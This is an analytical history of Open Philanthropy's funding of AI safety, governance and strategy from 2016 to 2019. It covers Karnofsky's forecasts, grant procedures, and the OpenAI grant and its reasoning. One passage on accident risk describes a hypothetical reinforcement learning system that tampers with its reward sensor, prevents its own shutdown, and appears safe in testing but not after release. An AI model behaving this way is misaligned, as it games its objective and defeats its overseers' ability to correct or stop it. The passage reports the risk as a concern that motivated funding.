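# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI governance and strategy, 2016 to 2019

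## What Open Philanthropy was and how it chose grants

Open Philanthropy is the former name of Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaking organisation that advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna on giving away their fortune. In 2016 the organisation, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, made the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence one of its main causes. Over the next three years it also became a funder of AI governance, meaning work on the norms, laws and institutions that shape how AI affects society. Its largest grant in that field was $55 million to found a think tank at Georgetown University. The organisation took its current name on 18 November 2025 and said in the announcement that it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion so far (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

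Open Philanthropy's decisions about AI are hard to understand without knowing its general habits as a funder, above all its willingness to back projects that would probably fail.

### From GiveWell to a separate organisation

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence and recommend them to donors of any size. In 2011 they added a side project with looser rules, GiveWell Labs. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) promised about a quarter of GiveWell's research time to giving opportunities of any form in any sector, with at least $1 million that donors had pledged in advance. Open Philanthropy grew out of this project. Karnofsky has also dated its start to 2012, the year he says he and Hassenfeld met Tuna and Moskovitz.

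The couple had needs that GiveWell's usual donors did not. They had billions of dollars to give over a lifetime, and they could hire their own staff and fund organisations that did not yet exist. Karnofsky drew this contrast in a New York talk on 22 May 2017 (GiveWell 2017, a contractor's transcript that GiveWell had not fully reviewed). The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, became GiveWell's partner in the project, which the two organisations renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant both openness to many possible causes and openness about the reasoning. At that stage the name was only a brand, and everyone who worked under it belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures.

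Open Philanthropy legally separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, gave two main reasons: the two groups chose grants by very different criteria, and Open Philanthropy's more debatable work might damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. The new body was a limited liability company that employed staff and recommended grants. Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose donor advises on where the money goes) normally paid the grants, so "an Open Philanthropy grant" is shorthand for a grant it recommended. The company form left staff free to recommend investments in businesses and even political contributions. It also meant that the company would not file non-profit tax forms, although the non-profits that paid the grants still filed theirs. Outsiders who want to know the reasons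 behind a grant depend largely on what the organisation chose to publish.

Giving on a large scale began in 2016. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported more than $100 million in recommended grants that year, up from less than $20 million in 2015. The 2016 total excluded a further $50 million for GiveWell's top charities. AI accounted for about $11 million, less than biosecurity (a bit over $21 million), criminal justice reform (about $20 million) or farm animal welfare (about $15 million). Karnofsky said the AI money went to technical safety research in universities and to existing organisations that could use it immediately, and he did not yet give governance its own heading.

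### Three tests and a taste for long odds

GiveWell looked for programmes that were proven, cost-effective and able to absorb more money. Open Philanthropy began one step earlier and chose causes, that is, whole problem areas, before it looked for anyone to fund. In the New York talk Karnofsky put its three tests for a cause as questions:

- **Importance:** how many people does the problem affect, and how much would a big win change for them?
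- **Neglectedness:** who else works on it?
- **Tractability:** how promising does the work that remains look?

The tests are hard to reconcile with a demand for evidence. Producing good evidence takes long, well-funded work, so a donor who insists on it will mostly end up with causes that others have already explored. Open Philanthropy made this argument in *Hits-based Giving*, an April 2016 post by Karnofsky that is the fullest statement of how the organisation thought about risk.

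Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will fail, because a few very large successes can outweigh the failures. Karnofsky's post starts from expected value. Suppose one grant of $1 million will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and another has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, Karnofsky considered the two equally good. This reasoning supports only indifference to risk. To justify favoring risky grants, he added that philanthropists don't answer to shareholders or voters and can therefore back ideas too early or too odd for companies and governments. He also pointed to venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the return, and to the history of philanthropy.

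Two cases from that history came up repeatedly. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in poor countries, including Norman Borlaug's work on wheat, and so helped start the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, whom the feminist Margaret Sanger advised, alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, when the subject was too controversial for government money. Neither donor could have shown in advance that the work would succeed. Karnofsky said of the Rockefeller grants, "If they had had a proof, the proof would have been wrong," in a San Francisco talk on 6 June 2017 that GiveWell (2017) also had transcribed.

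These stories show that a donor's long shot can pay off enormously, but the argument also depends on how often that happens, which they don't show. If the risky grant in Karnofsky's example had a 1% chance of success instead of 10%, its expected value would fall to 50 deaths prevented, a tenth of what the safe grant achieves. Karnofsky concedes that survivorship bias may be at work but replies that the examples do not come from a huge pool of candidates. That helps somewhat, but a count of the failures is still needed. The theory is also hard to test. Because it predicts failed grants, no single failure can count against it, and a fair test would need many grants and many years. When a listener in New York asked for the biggest failure so far, Karnofsky replied that most of the large grants were too recent to judge.

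The post also lists ordinary rules of prudence that the organisation would not follow strictly. Its staff would inform themselves about expert opinion without deferring to it. They would not hold back from a grant because the case was hard to put in writing, or give extreme weight to avoiding conflicts of interest. Karnofsky used himself as an example of such conflicts. He belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and shared a house with like-minded friends. A rule that kept friends from advising him or applying for money would have deprived him of some of the opinions he valued most. He promised that staff would disclose connections to the people deciding on a grant, look for the best counter-arguments, and consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant. But since August 2017 the organisation has not written publicly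 about personal relationships with the groups it funds, so readers of the later grant pages cannot tell how often such ties existed.

### How a grant won approval

Once Open Philanthropy had picked a cause, it tried to hire a specialist as program officer. This person set the strategy for the cause and proposed every grant in it. Each proposal needed an internal write-up with a rough estimate of the good the grant might do, the main worries about it, and probabilistic forecasts that staff could later use to check their own judgement. Karnofsky, as executive director, and Tuna, as president, then put critical questions to the program officer and gave or refused final approval. After the two had approved the basic idea, other staff rewrote the internal document for the public, so the published reasons are a reworded version of the original ones. Karnofsky wanted the public version written after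 this approval so that nobody would drop a good grant because it was awkward to explain.

How far did the program officer have to persuade them? The answer was a guideline that Karnofsky called the 50/40/10 rule, which divided each program officer's portfolio by dollars:

| Share of the portfolio | What Karnofsky and Tuna had to think of the grants |
|---|---|
| 50% | They find the case convincing and could defend it themselves. |
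| 40% | They are not fully convinced, but can see how they might be if they knew more. |
| 10% | They need not see the point at all, and defer to the program officer. |

In New York, Karnofsky added the condition that grants in the last share must carry no major risk or downside. The rule was meant to keep the organisation from funding only what two self-described non-experts could follow. He admitted that it also meant no single person could explain every grant.

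The AI programme fitted this model less well than criminal justice reform did, where Open Philanthropy had hired Chloe Cockburn from the American Civil Liberties Union and let her lead. Daniel Dewey, who became program officer for AI risks, worked on the subject full-time. Karnofsky, Helen Toner and Nick Beckstead, a program officer who also led the grants to the effective altruism community, gave it part of their time. Karnofsky was therefore helping to develop a programme whose grants he also approved, so Tuna presumably had to do more of the outside questioning that the procedure relied on.

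Luke Muehlhauser had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does mathematical research on AI safety, and by 2015 he was a research analyst at GiveWell. He later wrote Open Philanthropy's public account of its work on AI governance.

### What the terms mean

The staff were mainly concerned with what they called transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined it by its effect on the world, roughly as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

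*Technical safety research*, or alignment research, tries to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Typical projects try to build systems that detect when their own predictions are doubtful, or that keep working when circumstances change. *AI governance* concerns the norms, policies, laws and institutions, public and private, that determine how AI development affects society. Open Philanthropy published a definition along these lines only in December 2020, in Muehlhauser's post, so applying it to the grants of 2016 to 2019 means classifying them retrospectively. *AI strategy* is research into how AI may develop, who will control it, and which aims are worth pursuing as a result.

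An AI system that could plan a country's military operations would raise technical, governance and strategic questions. The technical question is whether it would do what its commanders intend. Governance questions include who may build and use it, and who inspects it. Strategic questions include which government or company is likely to have it first, and whether helping or delaying that party would make the world safer. Solving the technical problem would not settle the other questions, because a tyrant could use a perfectly obedient system. The technical question corresponds to accident risk, where the system does harm that nobody intended, and the others to misuse risk, where people deliberately do great harm with powerful AI.

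### Work on AI before 2016

GiveWell staff had been talking with MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, since at least 2011, partly because GiveWell's readers kept showing an interest in it. In 2014 they interviewed senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, to learn why mainstream researchers had engaged so little with the arguments that AI might be dangerous. They paused the inquiry when they heard about a conference on the same subject, which they then attended.

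The result was GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a "shallow investigation", GiveWell's term for a quick study meant to decide whether a topic deserves more time. It judged two kinds of catastrophe plausible. One was the loss of control described in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal at humanity's expense. The other, which had received less analysis but seemed potentially as important, was the use of AI as a weapon or a tool of social control. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought military uses of AI might be among the most serious and least studied risks of all.

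The case that the field was neglected was strong. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and the only large donation was $10 million from Elon Musk. The case for tractability was much weaker. The largest risks were probably decades away, so researchers closer to that time might do all the important work and make early efforts redundant. The staff responded by citing a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years, though the staff had not vetted those estimates. They also argued that a mature research field takes years to build. Both replies suggest that waiting would be riskier, but neither removes the objection.

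In the same study, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, now on the successor's website, Open Philanthropy's staff called it premature to advocate regulation because nobody yet understood the risks or the policy options well. They considered whether funding the field might provoke hasty rules, but guessed that more careful thought about policy would make such rules less likely. They left open what policy research could do against misuse, and whether a philanthropist should fund doctoral, postdoctoral or fellowship programmes.

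The first substantial grant came in the same year. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, was using Musk's donation to run an open call for research proposals on keeping AI safe and beneficial. About 300 applicants requested a total of nearly $100 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, in large part because it hoped that a potential funder would get a say in the selection. It got a say through Amodei, who joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those received funding. Howie Lempel, then a program officer, helped with logistics and budgets. Dewey was helping the institute run the competition, and Open Philanthropy hired him afterwards.

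Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the results. The competition had supported 37 projects. About eight of them were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, so they probably would not have been funded without its money, although the institute might have trimmed other grants to fit them in. Six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well. Lempel thought the benefits had been worth the money but was less sure they had been worth his time. The update is Open Philanthropy's own assessment, and the institute's staff read it before publication, but it is frank about weak points, including a growing concern that some applicants relabelled work they would have done anyway as safety research.

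Six of the 37 projects dealt with policy and strategy. After a brief look, Open Philanthropy thought, with low confidence, that it probably would not have wanted to fund any of them directly. It also suspected that at least some would have gone ahead without the competition.

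## Deciding to enter: the 2016 case for AI as a cause

On 6 May 2016 Open Philanthropy published two blog posts in which Karnofsky explained why AI would be a major priority that year. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* estimated how soon transformative AI might arrive. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* assessed the cause against Open Philanthropy's three criteria. AI had risen quickly in the organization's rankings. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy had made biosecurity its highest priority among global catastrophic risks and placed AI in a second tier, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms.

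Karnofsky wrote the posts in his own name and called his views fairly, but not perfectly, representative of his colleagues'. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy stated in its introduction to a list of staff writings on AI that it had no "institutional view" on the subject. The posts are best read as the reasons of the person with the most influence over the decision.

### A one-in-ten chance within 20 years

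The argument starts from Karnofsky's forecast that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident it would produce one of at least 1%.

The forecast covers more than machines with the full range of human abilities. Karnofsky added a more detailed definition to his rough one, and under it any of these developments would count:

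- AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then transforms civilisation.
- AI that can do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016.
- An AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives a change on that scale.

A broad definition makes the forecast more likely to come true. It also covers dangers unrelated to a machine escaping control.

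Karnofsky found little hard evidence about when advanced AI would arrive. The survey he trusted most was cited in the 2015 study. Asked for the year by which there was a 10% chance of machines doing most human jobs, respondents gave a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034. But he thought they had answered without much deliberation, and that people who study AI might be too enthusiastic about it. He found comparisons between computing power and the human brain even less helpful.

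Karnofsky gave more weight to long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young researchers who were also close friends of his. They and three other early-career researchers were listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. It was not clear that the list was long, or that any problem on it would take decades of trial and error to solve. Recent progress was also encouraging. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning, the method behind that progress, might be enough. Taken together, the group's opinions suggested a probability of 10% or more.

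Outsiders could not check this because the list was unpublished and the conversations were private. Karnofsky did not expect the post to convince many readers. He also quoted the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky said Ng might be right about some forms of AI, but he had found no systematic argument for the view. He wrote that without the 20-year forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. AI's high priority in 2016 therefore depended on the judgement of about half a dozen people and on Karnofsky's trust in them.

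Karnofsky had a particular reason to defend the number because he had earlier rejected appeals to "Pascal's Mugging", arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff justifies almost any sacrifice. He said that being unable to prove a probability is very low is no reason to think it is reasonably high. He considered this case different because the investigation could have come out the other way, for instance if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied. He also felt able to tell 10% from smaller probabilities. For example, he gave a 5% or lower chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

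### What was at stake, and who was working on it

Karnofsky expected AI to do good on balance, through benefits such as better medical diagnosis and fewer road accidents, and he thought the systems of 2016 posed few risks. He was concerned about the dangers of transformative AI, which might speed up the invention of some enormously powerful technology. The misuse risk was that a dictator or a terrorist group could use that technology to do "nearly limitless" and perhaps permanent damage.

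Karnofsky's example of accident risk was a reinforcement learning system, which learns to maximise a numerical reward. A very capable one might learn to do this by tampering with its reward sensor and preventing anyone from switching it off. It could look safe in testing and show this behaviour only after release. His rough impression was that a global catastrophe of this kind was not very likely, because people would take measures against it. He thought the stakes made the risk important anyway, and noted that people in the field disagreed widely about its size.

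Karnofsky tentatively ranked both dangers above the harm that automation might do to jobs and equality. He thought economic damage would probably build up gradually, leaving time to respond, and was less likely to amount to a global catastrophe. More people were also already studying it. This ranking steered any later governance work towards catastrophes and away from labour policy. He called AI something of an outlier in importance, but added in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's post that a few other causes were comparable.

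The claim that the cause was neglected needed some defence, because AI risk had been in the news. In 2015 Karnofsky had wondered whether the field still needed him after Musk's donation and the success of Bostrom's book, but he decided that it did. Companies and universities were spending heavily on AI but little on its risks. The few organisations that specialised in those risks mostly had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

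AI governance lacked institutions. Bostrom's group in Oxford worked on strategy, but Karnofsky wanted organisations with strong policy expertise to take up the subject as well. They would consider different ways transformative AI might arrive and how governments, companies and individual researchers should respond to each. With help from AI researchers, they would also look for early signs that a given scenario was becoming more likely. He was particularly interested in ways to limit misuse, and suggested that these organisations could start with nearer-term problems such as the abuse of drones and surveillance. He did not say which governments or companies most needed the advice.

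### Could anyone do anything useful yet?

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and he had put real weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much by then that current technical work would be irrelevant. He gave two reasons for changing his view. First, the argument is weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, the case he cared about most. Second, more conversations about open technical problems had led him to believe that much of the work was worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

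He also argued that even if the early research came to nothing, funding it would increase the number of people, especially technically trained people, who had thought about the risks. Open Philanthropy already supported this kind of slow growth in immigration policy and macroeconomic policy. His view of tractability was still modest. He saw "a reasonable amount of potential" and relied on importance and neglectedness for the rest of his case.

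A calculation with invented numbers shows how they could. Let the expected value of a grant be *p* × *V* × *t*, where *p* is the chance that the problem becomes real within the period, *V* is the value at stake if it does, and *t* is the share of that value that the grant saves on average.

| Invented case | *p* | *V* | *t* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy reform | 100% | $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |
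| AI grant | 10% | $100 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| AI grant, lower probability | 1% | $100 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| AI grant, lower tractability | 10% | $100 trillion | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million |
| AI grant, useless work | 10% | $100 trillion | 0 | $0 |

With a 10% probability, the AI grant is worth ten times as much as the policy reform, because the stakes are a thousand times larger. At 1%, the figure Karnofsky held with high confidence, the two are equally valuable. Low tractability reduces the grant's value more. If tractability is one in a million, the grant is worth a tenth of the reform, and if it is zero, the grant is worth nothing, however large the stakes.

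Karnofsky defended his estimate of *p* at length but gave no number for *t*. Yet multiplying a tiny *t* by a huge *V* is open to the same objection as Pascal's Mugging, and he had much less investigation to support *t* than *p*. The share *t* can also be negative if a grant makes matters worse, and high stakes then multiply the harm. He took that possibility most seriously for policy grants.

### Why policy work looked riskier than technical work

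Karnofsky was much more confident about technical research than about policy. He stated that there were important technical problems to work on, but said only that he "preliminarily" felt there was useful work to do on misuse, strategy and policy. He could list technical problems and knew researchers who could judge proposals, but Open Philanthropy was still having initial conversations about which misuse risks deserved the most concern.

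Karnofsky also feared that policy grants would backfire. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably do no good and might do harm by slowing useful systems or driving research underground or abroad. Grantees paid to think and talk about misuse would have a reason to seek as much attention as possible, and that attention would make premature regulation more likely. Sensational press coverage had the same effect, and he believed that efforts to publicise AI risk had already contributed to that coverage. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks, which would hurt technical safety work too.

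Technical grants seemed to carry less of this danger. In its 2015 study, Open Philanthropy had guessed that such grants were particularly unlikely to lead to regulation, since visible concern among computer scientists would probably make outside rules seem less necessary. Karnofsky now added that they might also help against misuse, because if research showed that accidents were fairly easy to prevent, people could turn their attention to misuse.

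He still saw a role for a funder in policy. AI risk had already received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that he thought premature regulation was a real risk whatever Open Philanthropy did. He was therefore interested in supporting institutions that would publish careful analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, and he would have been content if they simply argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

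This reasoning favours independent analysis over campaigning. Karnofsky had no demand to campaign for and feared the publicity needed to win one, whereas analysts can begin without knowing the answer. But he did not explain how a policy institute would escape the incentive he had described, since its staff would also gain money and influence if the public came to see AI misuse as urgent. His case against regulation also depended on the systems of 2016 being fairly harmless, so it would weaken as AI became more dangerous.

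*AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a survey by outside scholars of funders in this field, criticises their efforts as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues. The criticism applies to the field as a whole, but Karnofsky's reasoning would tend to produce that imbalance.

### What AI researchers said

In about the two months before the posts, Open Philanthropy sought feedback on its plans from AI and machine learning researchers with whom it had no strong relationship, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. Staff requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the day of publication. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers. Staff spoke to a couple of strong sceptics, fewer than they had expected. A few prominent researchers they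 suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who talked had not spent much time on the subject but seemed generally supportive. Karnofsky said the conversations made Open Philanthropy slightly more positive about its plans.

"Slightly" seems right. He published no count of supporters, and "most" of 25 could mean as few as 13 people, or 37% of the 35 approached. Researchers also have some reason to be polite to a funder that may soon pay for work in their field. The conversations make it less likely that AI researchers shared a strong objection that Open Philanthropy hadn't heard. They are only weak evidence that the risks were real, because most of the researchers had hardly considered them. People who build AI systems are also not the obvious judges of whether policy research would do any good.

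### The doubts he listed

Near the end of the post, Karnofsky listed his reservations. He acknowledged that his forecast was highly debatable and that planning for such distant risks might be futile. Accidents might prove easy to prevent, making the early work look wasteful. The well-funded laboratories had also expressed interest in safety and might do everything a philanthropist could fund. His general reply, drawn from hits-based giving, was that a funder in his position ought to take big risks and that this one was worth taking. He also preferred grants that would be useful in many futures to grants that relied on precise predictions.

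This is a fair answer to the fear of wasting money, but it does not address the fear of doing harm through careless publicity, which was also on the list. He relied on two precautions to avoid such harm: communicating cautiously, and asking many people for advice before making major grants.

Karnofsky also worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", where its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced its belief that AI mattered. The advisers behind the 20-year forecast were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he admitted that they were junior and unrepresentative. But he said he had access to no other discussions as detailed, and he thought it would be a mistake to discard what he had learned just because it came from friends. Staff had also discussed their broad conclusions with many other researchers and had seen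 few signs that the conclusions were clearly unreasonable. He also considered the connections a strength because they helped the organisation notice pitfalls.

The replies are a good reason to listen to the advisers, but they don't show how much to discount what the advisers said. Short confidential conversations are a weak check on months of discussion among friends. It would have been better if leading researchers from several fields had worked through the same questions at length and made their own forecasts. Karnofsky wanted this too, but doubted that such busy people would agree to it.

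### From sceptic to advocate

Four months later, Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) described how he had gone from sceptic to advocate of this cause. He gave a longer account in a personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

He first met the arguments about AI risk in 2007 and found them fascinating. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, their main proponent, and he assumed that the experts had strong counter-arguments they weren't bothering to give. His best guess was that future AI would be a tool that supplies information for people to act on, rather than an agent that pursues goals by itself. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI along these lines.

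After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks of AI or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. *Superintelligence* won a good deal of praise when it came out in 2014, though he had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico confirmed his new view that there was no "locus of relevant expertise" on these risks, because they mixed technical and social questions that no existing field covered.

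If Karnofsky was right, the silence of experts was not strong evidence against the cause. But without experts on the subject, nobody was qualified to confirm that it mattered. He said he knew of no one who had clearly thought more about it than Bostrom or certain staff at MIRI, and they already believed it was important.

Two broader changes made him more receptive. He used to distrust any project without "feedback loops", or chances to try something, see how it goes and adjust. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science convinced him that people had sometimes achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning. One of his examples was the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple logic to reach views on slavery and women's rights long before most people accepted them. This change mattered for AI governance in particular, because policy research on a technology that may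 be decades away offers very little feedback, and he would have had trouble justifying it by his old standard.

Karnofsky had also come to see the effective altruism community as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group, partly because it had been early to take AI seriously. As Open Philanthropy's document acknowledges, these changes drove one another, so they should not count as independent support for the cause. His growing respect for the community made its arguments about AI more credible to him, and the apparent success of those arguments increased that respect. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind, and said he would not necessarily consider readers who held his old views unreasonable.

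### Staff time before money

Open Philanthropy's first commitment to AI was the time of its senior staff, including a significant share of Karnofsky's own. By contrast, *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* set a target of at least $10 million in grants each for criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Karnofsky normally preferred causes with plenty of grants ready to make, because the organisation was shorter of staff than of money. AI offered few, but he made an exception because he thought early work would lead to much better opportunities later.

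Karnofsky warned that Open Philanthropy might not recommend large sums in this area for a long time. Besides grants to existing groups and technical researchers, he expected to look for independent analysis of strategy and policy. He was also considering fellowships for people who would know both machine learning and its risks. He promised a formal review, in about a year, of the programme and the staff time it used. AI was still taking up a lot of senior staff time when Dewey (2017) gave an update in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Dewey now listed "strategic risks", which depend on how influential actors respond to advanced AI, alongside the risk that the systems themselves would not reliably do what people want.

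## Judging who would build advanced AI

In his two 2016 posts, Karnofsky estimated when transformative AI might arrive but did not forecast who would build it. A funder of AI governance needs at least a rough answer to that question, because it hopes to improve the decisions of whoever is in charge. Open Philanthropy's answer is scattered across a grant page, those two posts, and talks and interviews by Karnofsky and Dewey. The staff stated some parts of it outright. Other parts are inferences from what they said or funded, and some of those inferences are weak.

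### A short list of laboratories

Open Philanthropy (2017) was most explicit when it explained a $30 million grant to OpenAI. It said it wanted to become closely involved with any of the "small number of existing organizations" in industry that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, advancing the state of the art, and employing top research talent. "Industry" meant anything outside academia and government, so OpenAI counted even though it was then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google owned, fitted best. The company Vicarious possibly fitted too, but it published so much less about its research that Open Philanthropy's staff could not be confident.

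Open Philanthropy also said that organisations of this kind would probably be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work, making their field respectable, and shaping policy discussions if transformative AI seemed close.

It is a fairly good inference that OpenAI or DeepMind would build transformative AI, though Open Philanthropy did not state this. Both laboratories aimed to build it, and Open Philanthropy thought them strong enough to take seriously. But at least the first two purposes would hold even if someone else built it first. For example, a famous laboratory that hires safety researchers makes safety research more respectable everywhere.

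The list is shorter than one Karnofsky had given ten months earlier. In May 2016 he named six heavily funded laboratories that had started since 2010: DeepMind, which Google had bought for $500 million; Google Brain; Facebook AI Research; Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab; Vicarious, which had reportedly raised $72 million; and OpenAI, whose funders had committed $1 billion. Open Philanthropy left Google Brain, Facebook and Baidu off the 2017 page without giving a reason. All three had money and talent, so the most likely reason is that Open Philanthropy did not see them as explicitly pursuing transformative AI.

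Open Philanthropy's staff relied "in large part" on their technical advisers to choose the two names. Two of those advisers, Amodei and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI by then, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the grant page before publication. The list may still be right, as few people who followed the field in 2017 would have left DeepMind off it, and Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding. But people who have just chosen to work at a laboratory tend to think it important, and the page gives no independent ranking to check their opinion against.

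Open Philanthropy was less sure about the balance between companies and universities. It wrote that involvement with industry would matter especially *if* industrial groups became more important relative to academic ones as AI advanced. The evidence it had already published suggested that they would. Karnofsky had quoted an unnamed, prominent AI researcher as saying that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began in the 1950s. But he used the quotation, like the list of laboratories, to argue that surveys of researchers might underestimate the speed of progress, not to predict that universities would fall behind.

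Universities still had an important place in the staff's plans. Dewey said in his 2017 talk that academic AI and machine learning already had the people with the skills that alignment research required. This suggests that companies might build the most powerful systems while universities trained many of the people who knew how to make them safe. This rough division of labour is also an inference, since neither Dewey nor Karnofsky described it.

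### Why the 20-year condition matters

Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why OpenAI was getting so much more than groups that worked only on risk. Part of its answer was that the whole cause would be disproportionately important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence over events than organisations that studied risk without advancing the technology.

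The staff did not explain why the early arrival of advanced AI would favour an existing laboratory. The obvious reason is that newcomers would have less time to recruit researchers and raise money. Over 50 years, the leading companies of 2017 might merge, fail or lose interest, and an organisation founded later might build it instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and that an existing laboratory has a 60% chance of playing the decisive part if it arrives by then but only a 10% chance if it arrives later. The overall chance that an existing laboratory is decisive is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15, compared with 0.6 in the early case. A funder that cares most about the early case could therefore put a lot of money into one of today's laboratories even if it believes they will probably not be decisive.

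Open Philanthropy cared most about the case in which transformative AI came soon. Dewey said that the staff increasingly thought they could make the biggest difference in that case, and that a major test of any project was whether it would be useful if artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI that can do roughly anything a human can, arrived within about 20 years. The staff were preparing for one possible future in which OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be the organisations that mattered. The 2017 page is therefore not an overall forecast that one of them would build transformative AI first.

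Open Philanthropy also expected its list of leading research groups to change. Its questions for later reviews included whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading groups, judged by its talent and its chances of making progress towards transformative AI.

The case for OpenAI depends heavily on timing, so an error about timing would affect it too. The forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy of letting badly derived beliefs about timing and the odds of ruin determine its funding, and invites readers to refute this. If transformative AI was closer than the staff supposed, existing laboratories deserved even more of their attention, but if it was much further off, the money might have gone to an organisation that would no longer matter by the time it arrived.

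Karnofsky explained the choice of OpenAI over DeepMind in a February 2018 interview, which Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. (Wiblin told listeners that Good Ventures was 80,000 Hours' largest funder.) Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy's money could seldom make much difference at industrial laboratories. OpenAI was an exception because it worked like an industrial laboratory but was a non-profit, so Open Philanthropy "jumped at the opportunity". The choice is therefore weak evidence of which laboratory the staff expected to win.

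### Breakthroughs and hidden teams

Whether a newcomer could overtake the known laboratories depends partly on what kind of progress AI still needs. In 2016 Karnofsky found that many people assumed advanced AI would take a very large number of specialised insights. On this view, a machine that did science might need quite different methods for reading papers, choosing questions and designing experiments. Others expected a few general methods to work for almost everything. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view, although deep learning's recent successes had given more support to general methods.

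This bears on who would build transformative AI, though he did not make that connection. If building it requires thousands of insights, no small group can supply them all, and outsiders can follow the field's progress paper by paper. If it requires only one to three more breakthroughs, as he thought possible, a single group might find the last one and move ahead of everyone else.

The small-team scenario, in which a small, perhaps unnoticed group builds advanced AI through a conceptual breakthrough, takes this further. Open Philanthropy came closest to it in the second 2016 post, when it warned that the risks would grow if AI improved quickly and unexpectedly, because society would have less time to adapt. It added that this might happen if a few conceptual breakthroughs turned out to have very general uses. Open Philanthropy was writing about speed, and did not say how large the group would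 be or whether anyone would be watching it.

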